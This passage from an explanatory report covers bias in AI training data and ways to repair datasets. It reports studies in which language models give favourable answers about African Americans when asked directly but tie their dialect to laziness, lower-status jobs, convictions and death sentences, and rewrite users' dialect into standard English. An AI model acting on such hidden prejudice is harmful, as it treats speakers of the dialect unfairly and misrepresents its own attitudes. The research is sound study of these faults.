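Here p_ref(x) is how common pages like x are in the reference set, and p_web(x) is how common they are on the web. If biographies make up 6% of both, their score is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5. If worked physics problems make up 1% of the reference set but 0.1% of the web, their score is 0.01 / 0.011 = 0.91. The classifier ranks the physics problems higher, although the reference set has six times as many biographies.

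The reference set also reflects who produced it. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and the largest sources are British and American news organisations.

Lucy and colleagues changed only the reference set to see how much it matters. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used those pages to identify the owners' occupations and locations, and scored another page from each site. They simulated keeping only the 10% of pages with the highest scores. When the reference set was pages linked from Reddit, the classifier kept 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages. When the reference set was Wikipedia, it kept 33% of sopranos' pages and 31% of composers' pages.

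### Whose writing the filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues tested their copy of the GPT-3 classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. These newspapers cover similar topics, and researchers can match a school's address with census data. The team compared 968 of the schools in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places had higher scores.

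The table applies their estimates to two invented schools. One point is a difference of 0.01 in the average score.

| | City school | Rural school | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | 0% | 80% | 5.5 points |
| Local adults with a degree | 60% | 15% | 2.7 points |
| Median home value | $800,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 points |
| Number of pupils | 2,000 | 250 | 1.8 points |
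| All four | | | 13.0 points |

These factors explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The researchers didn't know which pupils wrote the articles, so the study links the scores to places, not to individual writers.

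Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with other measures of quality, since richer schools might simply produce better journalism. The scores did not differ significantly between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the classifier's scores far better than the marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. None of these standards is neutral either, but a classifier that can't distinguish reliable from unreliable news is not measuring quality in any ordinary sense.

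Lucy and colleagues also simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. The GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average. Nearly every filter removed more of the organisations' pages than of the individuals' pages, although the researchers had expected organisations to score higher because they can pay editors.

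Language identification had a geographical effect. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although Lucy and colleagues had already limited their data to pages that another program considered English. Some of the pages mixed languages or included a translation, and others contained local names that the program took for foreign words. Asian websites had the lowest scores on all the language filters even after the researchers allowed for differences in topic. (Lucy and colleagues add that exclusion isn't always a harm, since some people would prefer that developers didn't use their writing.)

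A blocklist can remove a disproportionate share of the documents in one dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to find documents in African American English in 12 collections of training text. C4's blocklist reduced the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%, but reduced the number classified as African American English from 447,032 to 280,604, or by 37%. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a language model rated as educational, had the lowest share of documents in the dialect, at 0.0009%. The share was 0.03% in FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes.

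These counts are rough. Three annotators who speak the dialect checked a sample from C4 and found dialect features in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had selected. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. If the blocklist mostly removed documents of that kind, the loss of natural speech was smaller than 37%. However, every grammatical feature of the dialect that a separate program could detect was rarer after filtering.

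*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined text about particular groups instead of text by them. It tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. One, a blocklist of sexual terms, flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people. It also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. Another, a list of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged fewer of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%).

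Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show how much of all the text about each group the blocklist removes, or which group loses more. If at least one filter flagged 20% of all sentences about cisgender people and 10% of those about transgender people, the blocklist would remove 9.7% of the first and 7.7% of the second. If the two groups' sentences were equally likely to be flagged, the gap would be proportionally as large as the percentages suggest.

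Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong on the web. Two students also can't represent the range of opinion about offensive text, which varies with annotators' beliefs. Still, some of the errors are obvious, such as one filter flagging an explanation of how doctors examine warts. Stranisci and colleagues did not train any models, so their audit doesn't show how losing such sentences changes what a model writes.

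### The case for filtering

Developers filter training text because it usually produces better models for the same amount of computing. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained on the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu needed only a tenth as many tokens (words or pieces of words) to match one trained on 350 billion tokens of raw English text. In their own experiments with billion-parameter models, a quality classifier trained on many languages raised average benchmark accuracy from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish.

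Stranisci and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which filtering out toxic text reduced unsafe output but also lowered benchmark scores. A developer therefore can't assume that one filter will improve both safety and benchmark scores.

Turki and colleagues also argue that quality is a measurable property of text, and not only a matter of preference. Their best evidence is that a classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French documents much as a French classifier did. A model trained on the French text that the Nordic classifier selected scored slightly higher than one trained on the French classifier's selection. But the examples of good text in every language came from similar sources, such as exam questions and instructions with answers. Turki and colleagues accept that the classifier may have learned the format these sources share.

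Nait Saada and colleagues used models of 350 million parameters to test whether classifiers work by finding text that resembles the reference set. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' accuracy on school science questions but often made them worse at predicting the text in the reference set. In one experiment, the researchers built a reference set large enough to train a model on directly, and that model scored 50.1%. A second model, trained on the top 1% of web text after filtering with the same set, scored 53.8%.

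This is because the formula gives a page a high score if pages like it are common in the reference set and rare on the web, so a classifier mainly pushes the selection away from typical web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps by removing bad text, not by finding text like the reference set. This weakens the case for requiring training text to resemble Wikipedia. It doesn't show that everything removed was bad, because spam and a home inspector's website could both score low just because pages like them are common on the web.

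A further experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues supports this caution. If the classifier's score measured quality in general, training a model on high-scoring pages should also make it better at predicting low-scoring ones. They found roughly this pattern when they created poor text artificially by shuffling the words of ordinary documents, but not when they used the classifier's scores. They think the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

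The advantage of filtering may also shrink as models grow. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on unfiltered web text eventually predicted text better than models trained on any filtered version of it, provided that they were large enough and trained for long enough. A developer who kept everything would still have to deal with toxic output.

Filtering can also do harm that benchmark scores don't show. *FineVision* (2025) describes an earlier finding about models trained on images with captions. Keeping only English captions raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries, but reduced the models' knowledge of other cultures and made them work less well for poorer groups. None of the benchmark gains above are broken down by dialect or region.

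### From word associations to dialect

Language models can learn prejudice from the text that remains after filtering. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found prejudice in word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program calculates from the words that tend to appear near each word. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. First names common among white Americans had vectors closer to those of pleasant words than names common among Black Americans did. Psychologists had already found the same pattern in people's reaction times.

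Chatbots are harder to test because developers train them not to express stereotypes when someone asks about a group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, avoided the problem by never mentioning race. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave a model a text in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a text in standard American English, and asked about the person who said each. The results were similar whether the two texts had the same meaning or differed in content, as real texts do.

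For each adjective or occupation, they compared its probability after the two kinds of text:

association = average of log [P(word | African American English) / P(word | standard English)]

A positive number means the model links the word more strongly with speakers of African American English. The tests covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. For three of the models, the five words most strongly linked with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", as did the five that people had linked most strongly with African Americans in 1933 and 1951. The models' associations were more negative overall than those in any of the human studies. But when Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers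 were much more favourable. The contrast was sharpest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human ratings. Their strongest associations were all positive when the question named the group, but all negative when it used the dialect without naming the group.

Hofmann and colleagues used texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors to check whether the models were reacting to dialects in general or to unfamiliar spelling. Neither explanation accounted for the results. They also tested eight features of African American English separately, including "finna" (about to) and the use of "be" for habits. Each feature produced negative stereotypes, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

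In the employment test, the models matched speakers with 84 occupations. The occupations least associated with African American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, require a degree. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The average association was small, at −0.046, but it was negative for every model. If the logarithms are natural, a typical occupation was about 4.5% less probable after a text in the dialect.

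Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to judge imaginary defendants from a short statement. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of standard English and, in cases of first-degree murder, sentenced them to death more often. Larger models were no less prejudiced. No court or employer decides this way, and a real decision would involve much more information, which might or might not weaken the effect of dialect.

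### Newer tests of dialect and culture

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the dialect test with 2,019 pairs of tweets and three more recent models: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated the tweets one at a time, those in standard English got better ratings on average for every trait. Most differences were small or moderate, and one of the largest was in how articulate the tweets seemed.

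The gap widened when the researchers showed both versions of a tweet together, as an employer might when ranking candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. A test that shows a model one applicant at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in a system that compares applicants.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialects often widened the gap in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues stated which dialect a tweet was in. A model could have learned to avoid insulting a racial group without learning to treat that group's dialect as equally good English.

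The tweets have one weakness as evidence. The originals are in African American English, and crowd workers wrote the standard English versions. Someone paid to translate a tweet may write more carefully than the person who posted it, so the translations could seem more articulate for reasons other than dialect.

Dialect also affects how well a model serves the person using it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities that six models gave to different continuations of texts in the dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole test, all six tended to switch to standard English. A writing assistant that does this would keep changing how the user sounds.

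There is less evidence about hiring. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) tested Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 15 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence in African American English and one in standard English. Asked to choose "janitor" or "software engineer" for each writer, the model chose janitor for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English, while its choices for writers of standard English were split 8 to 7. The gap is large, but the sample was small and the choice was artificial. When asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, the model gave nearly the same answers for both groups.

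Two other studies looked at stereotypes about nationality, religion and sex. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) used debates written by several models in several languages. An even split would have given each group 20% of the negative roles, but Arabs got more than 80% of the roles linked to terrorism in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and language. On other topics, the results depended on the language of the prompt. On women's rights, Llama 3 assigned 85.5% of the stereotypes to Arabs in English but 70.6% to Indians in Hindi, a difference that an audit in English alone would have missed.

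*StereoTales* (2026) covered 23 models from ten companies. A quarter of the harmful associations it found appeared in at least half of the models. For example, 12 of the 23 linked Jewish characters with finance. This overlap suggests that shared data is a likely cause, since companies train on much of the same web text. But they also use similar post-training methods, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

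### Pretraining or later training

The best evidence on where stereotypes come from is from tracking models through their training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 copies of models with up to 13 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "lazy" or "diligent" in a statement about Italians. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

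In a small model called OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. After that, it changed little, even in post-training. To check whether the preferences came from the text, Yahia and colleagues measured how often the words in each pair appear together in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

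PMI = log [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

If one word appears in 10% of passages and another in 1%, they would appear together by chance in 0.1% of passages. If they appear together in 0.3%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 3. The model's preference for a stereotype tended to be stronger where the stereotyped wording had the higher PMI. This correlation was absent at the start of training and significant from about step 2,000 onwards.

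In a second experiment, Yahia and colleagues disrupted the part of the input that names the group, which weakened the preference. They then restored the model's internal activity at one point to see how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from the model before post-training restored about as much of it as the post-trained model's own activity. This suggests that post-training leaves the learned association largely intact, which is consistent with the polite answers and hostile associations that Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-4.

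However, post-training could also preserve or increase prejudice against dialects. Developers often train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score the chatbot's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often score them lower than texts in standard English. Yahia and colleagues did not test dialect, so their results don't rule this out.

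The link between quality filters and prejudice is weaker still. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Keeping the top 10% of documents by a quality classifier raised the bias score on one test by 3.7 percentage points for one text collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Chance could account for much of these changes. In a separate set of smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so two such models would typically differ by nearly 2 points. Removing Reddit from the data brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores on the two tests in opposite directions.

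Researchers still need an experiment to test whether filtering affects models' prejudice about dialect. Deas and colleagues counted documents in collections of training text, and Hofmann and colleagues tested finished models. Neither group trained the same model with and without the text that filters remove and then compared how the two versions judged speakers.

Scarcity is probably not the whole explanation. A model trained on very little African American English might misinterpret it, but that would not explain why the model links the dialect with laziness. The association more likely comes from what people have written about the dialect's speakers, or from the places where the dialect appears online. Deas and colleagues found song lyrics and posts by companies' social media accounts among the documents in C4, and report that more than a quarter of the texts in the dialect may be unsuitable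 for a model to imitate, although their three annotators agreed very little about which ones. Loosening the filters would let in more of this text too, so a model might interpret the dialect more accurately but still be prejudiced against its speakers.

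## Repairing a dataset

Most repairs to a dataset, like loosening a language model's filters, fix one fault and leave another as it was, or make it worse.

| Repair | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | Too few examples from a group | Wrong labels, if the new labels come from the same source |
| Correct the labels, or predict something else | Labels that are wrong or measure the wrong thing | A shortage of examples |
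| Resample or reweight | A group's low influence on training, or a false link between group and label | Wrong labels on particular people |
| Change labels to equalise the groups | A recorded gap that isn't real | A gap that is real, which it hides |
| Remove proxies | A model's ability to treat one group differently | The wrong labels themselves; useful information goes too |
| Add synthetic examples | Scarcity, if the generator knows the group well | Prejudice in the records it learned from |
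| Document the faults | Misuse by people who don't know about them | The faults |

### Checking labels first

More records from the same loan officers would contain the same kind of errors. A lender should therefore check whether the labels are right before planning a larger collection, even one that uses a pilot sample to choose the mix of records.

This can be fairly cheap. B has 520 recorded bad payers, of whom 120 actually repaid. The lender could pick 100 of the 520 at random and compare their records with bank statements. If 23 had repaid, it would estimate B's true repayment rate at 48% + 0.23 × 52% = 60%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. These 100 checks would show whether the officers misrecorded B's repayments or employers mistreated its members. The lender should also check some recorded good payers and some people from A.

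Sometimes a better label already exists, as when researchers replaced health costs with chronic conditions as the label. Often developers have neither a better label nor any outside record, so they turn to statistical repairs, which rely on an assumption instead of evidence.

### Reweighing

The best-known statistical repair is reweighing, which leaves every label alone and makes some records count for more in training than others. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record from group s with label y the weight:

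w(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it. The lender's records, with 120 of B's good payers marked as bad, give these weights:

| | Records | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, recorded good | 480 | 5.88% | 4.80% | 1.225 | 588 |
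| B, recorded bad | 520 | 4.12% | 5.20% | 0.79 | 412 |
| A, recorded good | 5,400 | 52.92% | 54.00% | 0.98 | 5,292 |
| A, recorded bad | 3,600 | 37.08% | 36.00% | 1.03 | 3,708 |

B's weighted repayment rate rises from 48% to 58.8%, the same as A's and close to the true 60%.

The effect on individuals depends on how the officers made their mistakes. If they picked the 120 at random from B's 600 good payers, someone from B whose true chance of repaying is q has a 0.8q chance of being recorded as repaying. A model that knows the group and approves anyone whose recorded chance is above one half then requires a true chance of 62.5% from B but 50% from A. With the weights, the cutoffs become about 49% for B and 51% for A, which nearly closes the gap.

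Now suppose the officers withheld the "repaid" label from everyone from B who was late with one instalment, and the model's inputs include late instalments. There are then no "repaid" records for such applicants to count more heavily, so the model will refuse them all whatever the weights are. Reweighing corrects a group's overall rate but can leave the officers' rule intact.

Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive repair called massaging, which changes labels until the recorded gap disappears. The number of changes needed in each group is the gap in recorded rates multiplied by the two group sizes and divided by the total:

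0.12 × 1,000 × 9,000 / 10,000 = 108

The lender would relabel 108 of B's recorded bad payers as good and 108 of A's good payers as bad, using a ranking model to pick the borderline cases. In this example, every change in A would be an error because A's labels were already correct.

Two sampling versions, which duplicate some records and drop others, serve learning methods that can't use weights. On the Adult income data, a decision tree's gap in approval rates between men and women fell from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points when the sampling favoured borderline cases, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting the protected attribute usually did much less. The gap in the Adult data was still 16.7 points after sex was deleted. In crime data on American communities, deleting an attribute based on the share of Black residents narrowed the gap only from 40.1 to 38.1 points. But in Dutch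 census data, deleting sex nearly halved the gap, from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) later tested reweighing, with less encouraging results. In models trained on a fixed dataset, reweighing lowered performance in every scenario and usually improved fairness only modestly.

Such losses of accuracy can be misleading, because the test labels may have the same faults as the training labels. For example, suppose a lender's model uses only each applicant's group. Trained on the raw records, it rejects everyone in B, and after reweighing it approves everyone. Its accuracy on 1,000 similar people from B falls from 52% to 48% when measured against the officers' labels, but rises from 40% to 60% when measured against what those people actually did.

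Reweighing also requires the lender to know who belongs to B, at least during training. In Europe, the lender may have to rely on Article 4a of the AI Act for this.

### When the true rates differ

The formula pulls both groups to the same rate, even if their true rates differ. It worked for the lender because groups A and B repay equally often.

| What is true of B | Recorded rate | Rate after reweighing | Error before | Error after |
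|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% repay; officers misrecorded 120 | 48% | 58.8% | −12 points | −1.2 points |
| 54% repay; officers misrecorded 60 | 48% | 58.8% | −6 points | +4.8 points |
| 48% repay; records correct | 48% | 58.8% | None | +10.8 points |
| 70% repay; records correct | 70% | 61.0% | None | −9.0 points |

In the third row, the lender will approve applicants from B who have only a 40% chance of repaying. The last row is arguably worse, because a repair meant to protect B makes B's applicants look less likely to repay than they are.

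Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examined that last case in a medical setting. They ran 3,000 simulations of a population with accurate labels, in which a 20% minority had a condition more often than everyone else (13.5% compared with 10%). Reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that a model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups shrank, but about three quarters of the reduction came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm.

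For a logistic regression that includes the group, Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighing shifts each group's predicted log-odds by:

logit P(y = 1) − logit P(y = 1 | group)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The overall rate is mostly the majority's rate, so the majority hardly moves and the minority moves a lot. In the lender's data, the shift is +0.44 for B and −0.05 for A. When the group with more cases was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 percentage points.

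Ionescu and colleagues accept that the same shift can be a correction. Doctors screen some ethnic minorities less often for postpartum depression, so the records may miss many of their cases. If they do, raising the predicted risk for those women might be right. Whether to do so depends on facts about screening that aren't in the dataset.

### Fairness constraints as a repair

Another approach leaves the data alone and restricts the model. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines when requiring equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates across groups, makes a model more accurate as well as fairer.

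The simplest case is the lender whose model uses only the applicant's group. Ordinary training produces a model that refuses everyone in B, because only 48% of B's recorded labels are positive. Equal opportunity rules out approving all of A and none of B, so if the lender treats each group as a block, it must approve everyone or refuse everyone. Approving everyone disagrees with 4,120 of the recorded labels and refusing everyone disagrees with 5,880, so training under this constraint leads to approving everyone, which is also the best rule for the true labels.

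Blum and Stangl prove this for models with many features, under several assumptions:

- Each group has a best possible rule, which may differ between the groups but approves the same share of each.
- That rule is wrong for the same fraction η of people in both groups, at random. Together with the first assumption, this means that the groups have equal true rates.
- The data on A are sound.
- B's true positives stay in the data with probability β₊ and its true negatives with probability β₋. Labellers then mark a fraction ν of the remaining positives as negative. All of this happens at random.
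- There is unlimited data.

If r is B's share of the population, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is the best rule for the true data whenever:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition rules out "refuse everyone" as the best rule, and the second rules out "approve everyone". Both hold easily if A is large and outcomes are fairly predictable. For example, they hold at any mislabelling rate below 100% if B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong for less than a third of people.

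The method works because random mistakes leave a random sample of B's good payers correctly labelled. The true positive rate in that sample is the same as among all of B's good payers, so a constraint on the rate is still valid when checked on the mislabelled data. The method would fail if officers marked down only people with a late instalment, because the remaining good payers would no longer be typical. Estimating the rate also requires enough correctly labelled good payers, and real datasets may have very few.

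Other repairs recover the best rule less often. Demographic parity fails when good payers are missing from the data, because the best rule then appears to approve too small a share of B. Blum and Stangl also analyse a form of reweighting that raises only the weight of B's good payers, until B's ratio of good to bad matches A's. For the lender, that weight is 1.625, which restores B's rate to exactly 60%. The reweighting works for missing positives alone or wrong labels alone, but can fail when B's data have both. Suppose 300 of 1,200 people in B deserve a positive label, two thirds of the other 900 drop out of the data, and labellers then mark half of the 300 as negative. This leaves 150 positives and 450 negatives, so the share of positives is still a quarter and the reweighting changes nothing.

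*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this setting. It also shows that they still suffice when some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', as long as η is an upper limit on the error and the groups' true rates remain equal. So the constraint works in more cases than the original proof suggested, but it still depends on equal true rates, the assumption that a lender with biased records is least able to check.

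### Balancing and worst-group training

Researchers who work on image and text models are usually concerned with a different fault, in which the labels are right but the model has learned a shortcut that fails for some people. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so a model trained to recognise blond hair can do well by detecting women.

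*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared several repairs on CelebA and three other datasets. It scored each repair by accuracy on the worst-performing group, where a group is a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men. One repair, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest error during training.

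| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, average of four datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% |
| Shrink every label class to the size of the smallest | 69.6% |
| Reweight to balance the groups | 78.4% |
| Shrink every group to the size of the smallest | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% |

Cutting every group to the size of the smallest discards about 97% of CelebA, yet it raised accuracy for the worst group from 79.7% to 85.6%. Idrissi and colleagues use results like this to question the advice to "just collect more data". Group DRO's lead comes almost entirely from one dataset of sentence pairs. Cutting the label classes to equal size lowered average worst-group accuracy across the datasets, mainly because of a large drop on online comments, but reweighting to balance the classes raised the average to 76.2% without using group information in training.

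Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. When they picked the model with the best average accuracy instead of the best worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer with few group labels should probably put them in the validation set.

Balancing often has no effect, though. Alloula and colleagues found that balancing X-rays by gender or race made little difference. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* explains why resampling had earlier failed to close the gap between men and women in X-ray diagnosis. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these appeared at different rates in men's and women's images, so balancing by sex did not address the cause of the gap. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model did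 equally well for both sexes.

The choice of groups also affected the results of the paper's tests, which covered four repair methods and up to 15 ways of defining the groups. A gap between two groups is therefore a reason to investigate before deciding whether to rebalance them.

### A causal explanation

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) explain such failures by examining cause and effect. They use Kamiran and Calders's balancing weights, with any unwanted factor in place of the protected group. They tested four situations.

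In the first case, the label causes the features, as a disease causes marks on an X-ray, and the unwanted factor is linked to the label only through some outside cause. Balancing should work here, and it did. The task was to tell small digits from large ones in images with a strip of coloured noise whose colour usually predicted the label. On images where colour and label were not linked, balancing raised accuracy from 72% to 88% overall, and from 38% to 84% in the worst group.

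In the second case, the features cause the label. For example, the wording of a review makes it helpful. Balancing the data made the model much less dependent on a marker planted in the text, and worst-group accuracy rose from 9% to 40%. But balancing doesn't generally produce the most accurate of the models that ignore the marker. Lending seems closer to this case, since income affects repayment and not the reverse.

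Balancing failed on the other two. One had a second shortcut, a green cross, which remained after the researchers balanced the colours. In the other, the colour depended on the digit and the unwanted factor together, so no part of the image reflected the factor alone. Accuracy in the worst group was zero.

Balancing can also create a link between group and a feature that were previously unrelated. Suppose half of each group has a high income. In A, 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners repay, and in B the recorded figures are 64% and 32%. After reweighing, 53.5% of B appears to have a high income, compared with 49.5% of A, because the lender has given more weight to B's good payers, who are more likely to be high earners. If the lender then adds a penalty for predictions that differ between groups, the penalty will discourage the model from using income, which was a fair feature. Schrouff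 and colleagues found this kind of conflict in the review experiment, where such a penalty worked better without balancing.

They also tried balancing CelebA, which raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Further tests suggested that another attribute, which they couldn't identify, was still unbalanced. A developer could use a causal diagram to predict whether balancing would fall short in this way, but someone has to know enough about the data to draw the diagram.

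### Synthetic examples

If a dataset has too few examples of a group and developers can't collect more real data, they can generate examples. For tables, an old method called SMOTE creates a new record with values between those of two similar real records. For images, developers use generative models to produce examples of the group and condition the dataset lacks.

There is good evidence that adding generated images to a dataset can help. Ktena and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, combined generated images with real ones in three areas of medicine. With chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, accuracy rose by 5.2% and the fairness gap shrank by 44.6%. Their generator could also learn from plentiful unlabelled images, which gave it information the diagnostic model would otherwise have lacked.

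Sagers and colleagues (2023) generated more than 450,000 pictures of skin disease for *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models*. Adding them to the training data improved a classifier that had few real examples, but the gains levelled off at about ten generated images per real one and were much smaller than the gains from adding real images.

A generator trained on the lender's records would reproduce their 48% repayment rate for B, so adding 8,000 synthetic applicants from B would also reproduce the officers' prejudice. The generator also can't accurately represent a group that is missing from its training data.

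Repeated use of generated data causes a further problem. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare cases disappeared first, and later models produced narrower and stranger output. Random sampling alone can make rare cases disappear. Suppose that five of the lender's 10,000 records describe older women from B, and that each generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. The lender draws 10,000 new records from the first generator, trains the next one only on those, and repeats the process. The chance that no records of older women from B remain is under 1% after one round, but about 42% after ten. The number of these records changes by chance in each round, and it cannot recover once it reaches zero.

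*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) found that chains of models trained on each other's outputs could lose accuracy, fairness and minority representation even when the first dataset was unbiased.

A developer who knows which data are real can limit model collapse fairly simply, by keeping those data in the training set. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that models did not collapse when each round added generated data to the real data instead of replacing them. Keeping five real records of older women from B prevents this group from vanishing from the data, but it gives the lender no new information about them.

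### Datasheets and machine-readable documentation

Some faults will remain after any repair, and the next user of the data needs to know about them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, first circulated in 2018) proposes that every dataset come with written answers to a standard list of questions, much as electronic components come with a sheet of operating limits. The questions cover why its creators built the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The datasheet for Sony AI's consent-based image benchmark is one example. A datasheet for the lender's records should state that loan officers decided who had defaulted and what rule they used.

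Some evidence suggests that people use datasheets when they have them. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked. The eleven who also got a datasheet opened it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others did. This small study recorded what engineers said in an exercise and didn't test whether they would build a fairer model.

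In practice, this documentation is often incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, a shorter form of datasheet, on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for use, where a warning about biased labels would belong, had the least text.

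Newer formats let software read the documentation. Croissant, which a group working through the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset's files and fields in a standard vocabulary. An extension adds fields for known biases, limitations and the demographics of annotators. Hugging Face and Kaggle produce basic Croissant files automatically, and in 2025 the NeurIPS conference began to require them for papers in its datasets track. However, a program can check only that the field for known biases is filled in, so "none known" would pass.

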